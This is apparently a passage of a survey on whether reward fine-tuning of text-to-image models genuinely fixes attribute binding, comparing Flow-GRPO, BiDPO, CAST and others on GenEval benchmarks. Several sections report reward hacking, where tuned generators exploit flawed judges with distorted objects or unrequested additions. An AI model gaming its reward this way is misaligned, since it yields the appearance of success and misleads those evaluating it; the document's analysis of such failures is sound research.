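Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects. Of every 17 training prompts, three covered attribute binding and 12 covered position or counting, where the base model was weak.

| GenEval task | SD3.5-Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
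| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| One coloured object | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Training without the KL penalty reached the same overall score, but image quality suffered.

Drawing the second object more reliably and colouring objects more accurately could account for nearly all of the rise in binding from 0.52 to 0.86, with no change in how the model pairs colours with objects. The rough estimate used earlier gives 0.51 for the base model and 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.84, for the tuned one, both close to the measured binding scores. The estimate is too crude to rule out better pairing, and counting swapped colours before and after training would be much more informative.

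### What BiDPO gained

SDXL has more room to improve at pairing attributes with objects, since its binding score is far lower than you would expect from its other scores. In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tuned SDXL with BiDPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO.

They built their training pairs automatically. FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator, made pictures from about 50,000 captions, and a VLM described the objects actually in each picture. An editing model then changed one detail, such as an object's colour, to make a second picture with its own caption. For pictures with exactly two objects, the researchers added captions that swapped the two attributes or gave both objects the same one (the swap and the leak described earlier). A VLM filtered out pairs whose picture and caption did not match. About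 42,000 training examples came from this set and 12,000 from VisMin, an existing dataset with real-world images.

BiDPO compares captions instead of pictures. It trains on both pictures of a pair, treating each picture's own caption as preferred and the other picture's caption as rejected. Each caption is therefore right for one picture and wrong for the other, so the model has to respond to the detail that differs to lower the loss on both.

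Liu, Peng and colleagues compared several versions:

| Training of SDXL | T2I-CompBench colour | GenEval two objects | GenEval binding | GenEval counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Supervised tuning | 58.7 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| DPO on pictures | 67.4 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| DPO on captions, one picture per pair | 23.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| BiDPO | 77.0 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
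| BiDPO with region weights | 79.4 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Supervised tuning, which trains the model to reproduce pictures from their captions, did not change the T2I-CompBench colour score. DPO on preferred and rejected pictures raised it by 8.5 points, and the full method raised it by 20.4. Comparing captions for only one picture of each pair ruined the model, probably because the model could lower its loss by denoising badly whenever it received a rejected caption.

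The comparison suggests that contrast between right and wrong examples matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss. Liu, Peng and colleagues say only that supervised tuning used "the composition-aware dataset", without specifying whether that included the edited pictures as well as the originals, or whether every version trained on the same number of examples. Supervised tuning did help in the Flow-GRPO experiments, where training on the highest-scoring picture of each group improved results over time, although less than Flow-GRPO did.

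The two benchmarks also differ on how much binding improved. GenEval's binding score rose only four points, from 0.19 to 0.23, or 16 of the benchmark's usual 400 images, which is small enough to be chance. Given SDXL's two-object and single-colour scores (the single-colour score rose from 0.85 to 0.90), the expected binding score would be about 0.49 before training and 0.70 after. The tuned model therefore drew more of the requested objects but still confused their colours about as often as before, at least on GenEval's unusual combinations.

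Part of the T2I-CompBench gain could likewise come from drawing objects that used to be missing. The training captions may also have contributed. One list of their sources includes the benchmark's test set, but a second list includes its training set instead and gives a total of 5,600 captions. That is eight times the 700 training prompts in each category, so the second list is probably correct. Even if it is, most of the attribute test prompts reuse adjective-noun pairs from the training set.

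The source of the training pictures bears on whether fine-tuning fixes attribute binding or masks it. Flow-GRPO can reinforce only successes that the model itself produces, though those updates may also change its behavior on other prompts. BiDPO trains SDXL on pictures from other models, which may show pairings that SDXL would almost never produce. When Liu, Peng and colleagues applied BiDPO to SD3-Medium, its score on GenEval 2 prompts with seven elements rose from 0 to 14.2. This is consistent with the formula, because the original model may have had a small chance of success that a limited set of images didn't reveal, and training on other prompts may have helped.

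### Showing the model which object was wrong

Diffusion-DPO learns from preferences between whole pictures, which don't identify the object with the wrong colour. Its loss adds up errors over the entire image, so if the preferred picture also has softer light and a tidier background, it rewards those differences as well. Flow-GRPO similarly computes one advantage for the finished picture and applies it to every region and every denoising step, so a well-drawn cube is penalised when a ball in the same picture has the wrong colour.

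BiDPO reduces the problem mainly by using edited pairs in which most of the picture stays the same. It also weights the loss by region, with full weight inside the boxes around the edited objects and half weight elsewhere. The exceptions are counting and spatial relations, where the whole scene matters. The region weights raised the T2I-CompBench colour score from 77.0 to 79.4 but left the GenEval binding score at 0.23. Without them, BiDPO still achieved most of its improvement over picture-based DPO.

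Another approach is to ask the judge about each object separately. In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a program lists objects, attributes and relations, and a language model turns the list into a prompt. A VLM then answers a yes/no question about each item, and the reward is the average probability of the right answer. Training SD1.5 with this reward and a curriculum raised its overall GenEval score from 42.1% to 53.9%. Using a single VLM score for the whole prompt as the reward raised it to only 44.0%.

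The average still doesn't show which object was wrong. With a perfect judge, an image for "a red cube and a blue ball" would be scored on two questions about objects and two about colours. An image with the colours swapped would fail both colour questions and score 0.5. An image with a red cube and no ball would fail the questions about the ball and its colour, and also score 0.5. The separate questions give partial successes more credit, but the model still receives only one number.

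A curriculum controls the difficulty of the prompts during training. Wang and colleagues define difficulty as

number of objects × max(1, attributes per object) × max(1, relations per object)

A prompt for a red cube and a blue ball has a difficulty of 2, or 4 if each object has two attributes. The researchers made 10,000 prompts, spread evenly over difficulties from 1 to 10, and compared three orders for presenting them in training. With random order, SD1.5 peaked at 52.1% on GenEval. Moving gradually from easy to hard prompts, with some mixing of levels, raised this to 54.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the order.

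Curricula make informative groups more common, though they do not locate errors within a picture. On a simple prompt, even a weak model will sometimes get everything right, and the update can reinforce those successes. If the changed weights also help with harder prompts, groups for those prompts will start to contain successes too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the judge mattered more than the order of the prompts. When they used InstructBLIP, an older VLM, to answer the questions, SD1.5's GenEval score stayed at 42.0%.

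## Three answers: repair, elicitation and masking

A higher binding score after fine-tuning has three possible explanations. Repair means the tuned model has learned a new way of joining attributes to objects. Elicitation means the base model could already join them but often failed to, and training made it succeed more often. Masking means the process that mixes up attributes is still at work, and only the judge's score or the results on familiar prompts have improved.

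Someone who just wants a picture of a red cube and a blue ball has no reason to prefer repair to elicitation. The difference matters for what further training could achieve, because elicitation cannot exceed the base model's abilities. Masking matters to everyone, because the errors either remain in the pictures or return when the prompts change.

### The case for repair

Liu and colleagues come close to claiming that Flow-GRPO repairs binding. They write that it "captures object number, color, and spatial relations, generalizing well to unseen object classes". When they trained on 60 object classes and tested on 20 others, the binding score rose from 0.47 to 0.77. Memorising which colours go with which training objects would not produce that gain. But it is an inference from their results that training taught SD3.5-Medium a binding rule. They never say that the model lacked one before training,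 and a model that already had one could also improve on new objects.

The evidence that further training can replace one binding method with another is firmer, but it comes from a language model. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a text puzzle. Each puzzle listed coloured shapes and assigned an item to each shape, and the model had to name the item that went with a given colour. To answer for "red", it had to work out which shape was red. Its accuracy was 100% on lists of up to eight objects, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones.

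The researchers then continued the training with pictures of the shapes instead of text descriptions, and finished with a mixture of both. Accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5%, though the model had still never trained on more than eight objects. Pictures take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the model might have improved because it got used to longer inputs. To test this, the researchers added filler tokens to the text puzzles, which raised the text-only model's accuracy to only 57.5%.

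To find out what had changed, Buzeta and colleagues built pairs of inputs for which relying on a shape's position in the list would give a different answer from matching the colour word. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on list position. After training on pictures, where no shape comes first or second, the model mostly matched the colour word.

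Buzeta and colleagues' result shows that repair is possible, though they make no claim about image generators or reward fine-tuning. Their new training included cases in which the old shortcut failed, which suggests that repair depends on such cases. GenEval's binding prompts always put each colour directly before its object, so training on them would not penalise a model that relied on word order and would fail on "a cube and a ball, the first red and the second blue".

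### The case for elicitation

The best-known argument for elicitation also concerns language models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes correct answers more frequent but adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

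A correct answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the written reasoning behind some of the rare successes. Of 25 hard problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Pictures come with no written reasoning, so luck is harder to rule out for image generators.

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found a similar reversal in SD3.5-Medium. Four versions tuned on GenEval beat the base model on GenEval 2 when each model generated one picture per prompt, but all four scored below it when each model generated 128 and only the picture rated highest by the evaluation metric counted. Tuning had improved typical pictures but made rare, very good ones less likely. GenEval 2 also tests counting and spatial relations, so the reversal does not show which model matches attributes to objects better.

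For *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to generate images of simple shapes. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue circle. With ordinary prompting, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others failed. But from about 6,000 steps, all five runs could draw small blue circles if the researchers adjusted the model's internal vectors or exaggerated the colour in its input. Park and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive science to describe this result, saying that the model had the competence to draw a small blue circle before its performance showed it.

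They studied original training, not fine-tuning. Their models had to combine a colour and a size in a new way, but each picture contained only one object, so the colour could not end up on the wrong object.

Evidence also comes from inside fine-tuned models. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave language models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, then asked what was in one of them. This is a binding task, with boxes and contents in place of objects and colours. The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% right, and 72 of its attention heads together could do equally well without the rest. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy to 82%. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the model".

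Their results are partly consistent with repair. In the two models tuned on arithmetic, the same 72 heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy on their own, which accounts for less than half of the 16-point gain. When the researchers searched these models again, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72, so fine-tuning had both strengthened the old mechanism and added to it.

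None of these experiments tested whether a tuned image generator pairs colours with objects using a method it had before tuning. The case for elicitation in attribute binding therefore depends on analogy and on the formula for ideal training, in which tuning only changes the probabilities of images the base model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues make an exception for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, because they found that it can add new reasoning patterns. BiDPO also learns from a stronger model's outputs, so it should have a better chance of repairing binding than Flow-GRPO, although its gain on GenEval's binding prompts was small.

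### Two kinds of masking

"Masking" can mean two things. The judge may accept more pictures even though they are no better, or the pictures may be better only for prompts close to the training prompts.

False scores are a form of reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators that raised their rewards "without genuinely learning to produce geometrically coherent images", with faults such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. These results show that judges can overlook serious faults. But a picture with a misshapen racket can still have every colour on the right object, so the results don't show that binding scores are false.

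Narrow gains come from shortcuts. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to existing abilities. They call an ability "weakly relevant" if it is enough for the fine-tuning data but fails on the wider task. The text-only model of Buzeta and colleagues had such a shortcut, and so did the VLM that Haputhanthri and colleagues trained to answer search questions directly.

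The two kinds of masking need different tests. People can expose a false score by looking at the pictures for benchmark prompts, but this won't show that a gain is narrow, because those pictures are correct. Testing on new prompts can expose a narrow gain, though a false score may go undetected if the same faulty judge scores the results. The remedy for a false score is a better judge, and the remedy for a narrow gain is more varied training prompts.

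### What each answer predicts

Five kinds of test can help distinguish the three answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as which object is red, from a model's internal vectors. In an intervention, researchers change those vectors or an attention pattern and observe how the picture changes. The last column marks where answers lead to the same prediction.

| Test | Repair | Elicitation | Masking: false score | Masking: narrow gain | Same prediction |
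|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge pictures for benchmark-style prompts | More are correct | More are correct | Few or no more are correct | More are correct | Repair, elicitation, narrow gain |
| Many pictures from the base model | Correct pairings no more common than swaps | Correct pairings more common than swaps | No prediction | No prediction | None |
| New combinations, judged by people | Gain carries over | Gain carries over | Little or no gain | Gain shrinks or disappears | Repair and elicitation; both kinds of masking |
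| Probes before and after tuning | Pairing readable only after tuning | Pairing readable before and after | Little change | Little change | Elicitation and masking, if the pairing was readable before |
| Interventions | Tuned model pairs by a new method | Strengthening the base model's own method gives correct pairings | Old faulty method still decides the colours | Old faulty method takes over on unfamiliar prompts | Both kinds of masking, on unfamiliar prompts |

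Repair and elicitation predict the same results on the two tests that use only the tuned model's pictures, so telling them apart requires evidence about the base model.

Sampling many pictures from the base model provides such evidence, but it is easy to misread. If the base model always draws the cube and the ball but assigns red and blue to them at random, the chance of at least one correct picture in eight is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. With three objects and three colours, random assignment is right one time in six, and the chance of at least one correct picture in eight is still 77%. One correct picture among several is therefore weak evidence of ability. A more informative measure is the share of pictures with the colours on the right objects, among those that contain both objects and both colours.

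Occasional success before tuning is also compatible with repair, because the model could learn a binding rule from pairings it first got right by chance. Flow-GRPO's judge rewards a lucky pairing as highly as a reliable one, but over thousands of prompts the model can get that reward consistently only by using the prompt's information about which colour goes where.

Jain and colleagues define a capability partly by whether a probe (a simple linear readout) can recover the right answer from some layer of the model, but the model may not use that information. Finding the correct pairing in the base model is therefore consistent with elicitation, but equally with masking if later parts of the model do not use the pairing before or after tuning. Researchers can settle this by intervening to change the stored pairing and checking whether the colours in the picture change too.

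### Why more than one answer can be right

The answer may differ between the parts of an image generator. Park and colleagues took the module that processes the input from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the same model. The combined model could draw small blue circles from about the stage when the internal adjustments began to work. The part that makes the picture had therefore learned to draw them while the input module was still improving. Later training elicited that ability by repairing the connection between the two parts.

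Similarly, SD3.5-Medium's text encoders might already represent which object is red, while its denoiser makes poor use of that information. If fine-tuning taught the denoiser to use it better, a probe on the text vectors would correctly show no change, and an intervention in the denoiser would correctly show a new way of binding attributes.

The answer may also depend on the prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares SD3.5-Medium with a version fine-tuned using Flow-GRPO. When prompts did not specify a position, people were as likely to find a correct picture among about three from the base model as they were to judge a single picture from the tuned model correct. When prompts did specify a position, such as one object left of another, people found a correct picture among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single picture from the tuned model was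 correct 92% of the time. Elicitation easily explains the results for prompts without a position, but it is a weaker explanation for the others, because the base model rarely draws the right layout. Masking may also contribute, since a detector-based judge exaggerated the tuned model's lead over the best of 16 base-model pictures, although people saw a lead too.

Repair would seem unlikely if the base model already paired attributes with the right objects far more often than it swapped them, and if the same components did the pairing before and after tuning, because the model would have had little left to learn from training.

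Elicitation in its strictest form follows the formula for ideal training, so the odds of a correct picture should rise by the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average factor of about six, but sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation between prompts. This is evidence against only the strict form, because Mroueh showed that Flow-GRPO's normalisation favours rare successes, and the gains were larger where the base model was weaker. Stronger evidence against elicitation would be a set of prompts on which the base model pairs colours no better than chance over thousands of pictures and the tuned model pairs them reliably. The number of pictures has to stay realistic because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random output would eventually contain a correct answer.

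A blind comparison by people can rule out a false score. Narrow gains are harder to rule out, because a sceptic can always ask for a prompt further from the training data. Researchers can at least decide beforehand how far from the training data the test prompts should be. For Flow-GRPO, a fair test would change the sentence structure as well as the objects, because a model given new nouns in the old template could still use a shortcut based on word order.

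## Are the higher binding scores real?

Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO with rewards from GenEval's object detector and colour classifier, then scored it with the same two models, though they kept the test prompts out of the training set. Huang and colleagues, who built T2I-CompBench, likewise fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model on pictures they had selected with the benchmark's own metrics. If a model learns to exploit a flaw in the metric, testing it on new prompts won't reveal this, because whatever raised the reward in training will also raise the test score.

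GenEval's detector has such quirks. It was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. Kamath and colleagues show a table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 model, that the detector labelled a bench. A generator trained against this detector could score higher by drawing tables as they appear in COCO, without changing how it assigns colours.

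### How far GenEval's scorer drifted from people

Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements of GenEval pictures, three for each picture. Annotators judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so they could accept a picture that was correct but ugly. The percentages below cover all six GenEval tasks, with the original prompts.

| Model | GenEval's scorer | People |
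|---|---|---|
| SD2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| SD3-Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| SD3.5-Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the two oldest models, the scorer's results are within about three points of the annotators'. For newer models, they are too low by as much as 17.7 points. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, in which generators began to make different kinds of pictures while the scorer stayed the same. The drift also affects rankings, since the scorer ranks Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, but the annotators rank it first.

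Kamath and colleagues point out that some of the scorer's rules can fail correct pictures. It judges positions by the boxes around the objects, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. It also doesn't always mask the background properly when objects have holes, which can distort its colour readings. Such errors make the models look worse than they are. But the scorer can also score a model too high. It gave SD2.1 a score of 44.8, while people gave it 42.5.

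If the scorer wrongly fails some of the base model's pictures, training can raise the score by making pictures easier for the detector to recognise, even though people would have accepted the earlier ones too. A tuned model is therefore not necessarily better than its score indicates. The gap between people and scorer was 5.4 points for SD3-Medium and 7.4 for SD3.5-Large. If SD3.5-Medium had a similar gap, removing it would account for roughly a fifth of Flow-GRPO's rise from 0.63 to 0.95. This estimate is rough because false passes and false failures partly cancel in the overall figures.

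Human judgements suggest that much of the gain in binding scores is real. People who compared a Flow-GRPO model with its base model for Bhatnagar confirmed that the tuned model was ahead, although the detector and a VLM judge erred in opposite directions.

### What tuned models score on GenEval 2

GenEval 2 replaces both the prompts and the judge. Its prompts use 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to answer one question about each element of the prompt and records the probability the VLM assigns to the right answer.

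The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates what share of the elements are right. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one low value pulls it down sharply. If a picture gets 0.95 on three elements and 0.10 on a fourth, the arithmetic mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.54.

Soft-TIFA's geometric mean is higher for a randomly chosen correct picture than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time. With the same VLM, the figure is 92.4% for VQAScore, an older method that asks a single question about the whole prompt. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, VQAScore also became less reliable on generators released after the VLM it used. Soft-TIFA stayed more reliable, although they warn that it could eventually drift too.

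The new score is too high on whole prompts. Annotators found 31.0% of Gemini's pictures entirely correct, but its geometric mean was 44.6. For Qwen-Image, the figures were 26.8% and 33.8. This is partly because a picture with one wrong element still gets a substantial geometric mean, whereas annotators counted a picture as correct only if every element was right. The arithmetic mean was within two points of the human score for each of the four newest models.

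Researchers soon began training on GenEval 2 as well. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SD3.5-Medium with the benchmark's own metric as the reward. Training with Flow-GRPO raised the score on held-out prompts from 0.24 to 0.50. ExploreNet, a variant that learns where in the half-finished picture to add random noise during training, reached 0.57.

Li and colleagues also used judges that were not involved in training. A GPT-4o judge's average rating rose from 4.03 for the base model to 4.51 with Flow-GRPO and 4.73 with ExploreNet. On the original GenEval, the scores were 0.62, 0.70 and 0.74. The improvement therefore extends beyond the judge that supplied the reward. But Flow-GRPO gained eight points on GenEval in this test, compared with 32 when GenEval's own detector supplied the reward. Training on GenEval's sentence templates probably explains much of the difference,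 and learning to produce images that suit the detector may explain some of it.

One of their control runs, which used stronger noise spread evenly over the picture, shows that the training metric can also mislead when comparing tuned models. The run scored lower than Flow-GRPO on GenEval 2 (0.44 versus 0.50) but higher on the original GenEval (0.74 versus 0.69). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the reversal could partly be chance.

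Three annotators also compared pictures in pairs and said which they preferred. With ties counted as half a win, ExploreNet won 67.2% of its comparisons, Flow-GRPO 45.0% and the base model 37.7%. However, an annotator may prefer a picture even if its colours are on the wrong objects.

### Reward hacking in Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains for a long time on a flawed reward. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece as a language model generates text, for about 3,000 steps. The rewards included HPS, which predicts which pictures people will like; Grounding DINO, which detects the objects named in the prompt; and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also tried combining HPS with Grounding DINO.

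The models improved mainly on scores similar to their own reward. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised that reward, but scores for beauty, human preference and image quality fell. Training with HPS made the pictures more colourful and raised their beauty scores, but measures of composition and agreement with the prompt declined. The HPS-trained model's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier but did not prevent the distorted objects that appeared with every reward.

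Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to find out why the rewards had allowed these distortions. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained visible faults.

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs, so in most cases its score provided no training signal against the fault. HPS did barely better than chance, even though it is designed to predict what people like.

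A tie can be correct, though. If both pictures show a bird above a pair of scissors, a detector that checks only for those objects and their positions should give them the same score. The 143 ties show that Grounding DINO misses bad drawing, but they don't show that it misses swapped colours.

Training with Grounding DINO also improved agreement with the prompt according to other judges. On WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require background knowledge, GPT-4o rated the smaller Janus-Pro's consistency with the prompt at 0.242 before training and 0.291 afterwards. Training with ORM raised it to 0.321. The larger Janus-Pro gained much less from Grounding DINO, rising from 0.434 to 0.445. GPT-4o also rated the smaller model's pictures as more realistic after training with Grounding DINO, at 0.410 compared with 0.355, so the apparent loss of quality depends partly on the judge and the prompts.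 WISE does not test binding specifically, but these results suggest that the detector reward did more than produce a false score.

### Realism and binding can come apart

Whether a picture is drawn well or badly, its colours can be on the right objects or swapped, so researchers have to check the colours separately from image quality. The exception is severe damage, which would affect binding as well, because a ball reduced to a blue smear is no longer recognisable as a blue ball.

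Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on the GenEval reward with and without a KL penalty, then measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training. Their results show how far GenEval scores and image quality can diverge.

| Measure | Base model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
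| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |

GenEval's scorer rated the two tuned models equally, but their image quality differed. The base model's DeQA quality score was 4.07, which fell to 2.77 after tuning without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. GenEval's reward is the same for a crisp red cube and a blotchy one if the detector and the colour classifier recognise both, so the reward alone doesn't keep the model drawing crisp cubes. When the penalty is added, the formula for ideal training implies that pictures with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model, which mostly drew clean cubes.

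These figures also make it less likely that the high score depended on degraded images that the detector misclassified. If it had, restoring image quality should have lowered the GenEval score, but it stayed at 0.95. The model could still have learned to raise the score in ways that don't harm quality, such as drawing objects large and far apart. The KL penalty would only partly discourage this.

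With the penalty, training takes longer to reach the same reward, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. In a separate experiment, they rewarded PickScore, another predictor of human preference. Without the penalty, image quality did not fall, but different seeds produced nearly identical pictures, which they would not have detected by measuring quality alone.

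### Rewards that are harder to exploit

Another remedy is to reward what the original judge missed. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by asking the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained unrealistic faults. An automatic procedure then refined the question's wording using about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, although some of those pairs may have been used to refine the question.

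Adding ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism on WISE from 0.410 to 0.555 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.291 to 0.315. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS, realism again improved, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547 as the pictures lost some of their exaggerated colour.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, post-trained FLUX.2-dev on a combination of several rewards. One came from a preference model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them. A VLM also checked each image against a rubric for its prompt. The rubric covered whether the requested content was there and, only for prompts that had to be followed strictly, whether FLUX.2-dev had added anything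 unwanted.

The checklist alone was a poor reward. A model trained only on its questions about requested content won 36.6% of comparisons with the untuned FLUX.2-dev, according to a Gemini judge. When Ban and colleagues combined those questions with the preference reward but left out the ones about unwanted additions, the model sometimes added objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also drew a solid wooden horse on the table.

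The same trick could produce a false binding score. Suppose a checklist asks only whether the picture contains a red cube and a blue ball. A model could pass by drawing a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball, without having learned which colour belongs to which object. Asking whether the picture contains anything else would catch this.

After the first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures in which the tuned model had done worse and found two recurring hacks. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. They trained again with a detector for each hack, which cancelled any positive preference reward for a picture with the hack but gave no bonus for a picture without it. Models trained with this veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the base model. When the researchers instead added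 a bonus for avoiding the hacks, the figure was 52.6%, which suggests that the bonus had become a distracting target.

The veto did not improve the overall win rate, which was already 64.2% for the first-round model. Averaging the weights of the two models raised it to 66.0%. On Arena itself, the averaged model scored 69 points above the original FLUX.2-dev, enough to win about 60% of direct comparisons. These figures measure overall preference, so they don't show how much binding improved.

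Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, address binding more directly, because their reward depends on where in the picture the error is. Where Flow-GRPO gives the whole picture one advantage, CAST computes a separate advantage Aₖ for each element k of the prompt, by comparing the picture's score on that element with those of other pictures for the same prompt. It then combines them at each location p:

Mₚ = Σₖ Aₖ wₖ,ₚ

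The weight wₖ,ₚ shows how strongly a VLM's attention links the words for element k to location p, and it averages 1 over the picture. Suppose the cube's colour has an advantage of +1, the ball's colour has −1, and each object fills half the picture. If each colour word has a weight of 1.8 in its own object's half and 0.2 in the other, the cube's half gets 1.8 − 0.2 = +1.6 and the ball's half gets −1.6. Training then reinforces the steps that produced the cube and discourages those that produced the ball. A single advantage based on their sum would have been zero.

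Yu and Lu tested the parts of the method on FLUX.2-dev, using the same number of training images in each test. The scores are averages over the elements of GenEval 2 prompts, so they are not comparable with ExploreNet's whole-prompt scores.

| Training of FLUX.2-dev | GenEval 2, elements |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| Flow-GRPO, one advantage per picture | 84.5 |
| Separate advantages, no locations | 85.1 |
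| Separate advantages, locations shuffled | 85.0 |
| CAST | 86.0 |

CAST gained about twice as much as Flow-GRPO. The run with shuffled locations is the most informative control because it used the same scores and attention maps but matched them incorrectly. It did no better than using no maps. Directing the reward to the right object therefore seems to help. However, the differences are small, and the main results include separate scores for counting and position but not for attributes.

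The same Qwen3-VL-8B that supplied CAST's rewards and attention maps also graded the finished model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a simple check in which a second VLM, InternVL3.5-38B, answers the same GenEval 2 questions. If only the training judge's score rises, the gain is suspect. Two VLMs can still share a weakness, such as confusing the colours of objects in a crowded scene, so people also need to count the swapped colours in some of the pictures from before and after tuning.

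## Can the untuned model already bind, given more tries?

If fine-tuning only makes an existing ability more reliable, the base model should also succeed when it gets several attempts at the same prompt. Researchers test this with best-of-N sampling, in which they generate N pictures from different seeds and keep the one that a program or person ranks highest. If the ranking always puts a correct picture first when there is one, the test shows whether the base model drew any correct pictures.

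Suppose the base model gets a prompt right with probability p per picture. All N pictures are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one correct picture is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.3, eight pictures include a correct one about 94% of the time.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and an average over many prompts can hide large differences between them. Two models could each get 30% of their pictures right, one by succeeding 30% of the time on every prompt and the other by always succeeding on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. With eight tries per prompt, the first would solve 94% of the prompts and the second would still solve 30%. A run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't get a prompt right. At p = 0.01, a batch of 128 pictures contains no correct one about 28% of the time.

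### SD3.5-Medium against its tuned version

Bhatnagar asked how many pictures from SD3.5-Medium it takes to match one from its Flow-GRPO version. Of the 398 test prompts, 258 combined GenEval's usual objects in harder ways, such as three objects in three colours. The other 140 used everyday objects that the reward's detector does not recognise. All 398 prompts were new to the tuned model, though they followed GenEval's wording.

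Two automatic judges scored the pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if both passed it. One applied GenEval's rules with a different object detector but the same CLIP colour classifier that had supplied the reward. The other was a VLM that answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. A second VLM was the picker. Three people who had no part in designing the study also labelled pictures, without knowing which model had made them.

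Before generating any test pictures, Bhatnagar chose as the main comparison the picker's choice from 16 base-model pictures against a single picture from the tuned model. The base model lost by 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). The tuned model also led in two checks by people, but by only 5.5 and 6.5 points.

Much of the deficit arose because the picker often passed over a correct picture. When Bhatnagar used the judges' verdicts to pick, 7.5 base pictures per prompt were enough to match one tuned picture. In a later check, human labellers looked at up to eight base pictures per prompt, one at a time, until they found a correct one.

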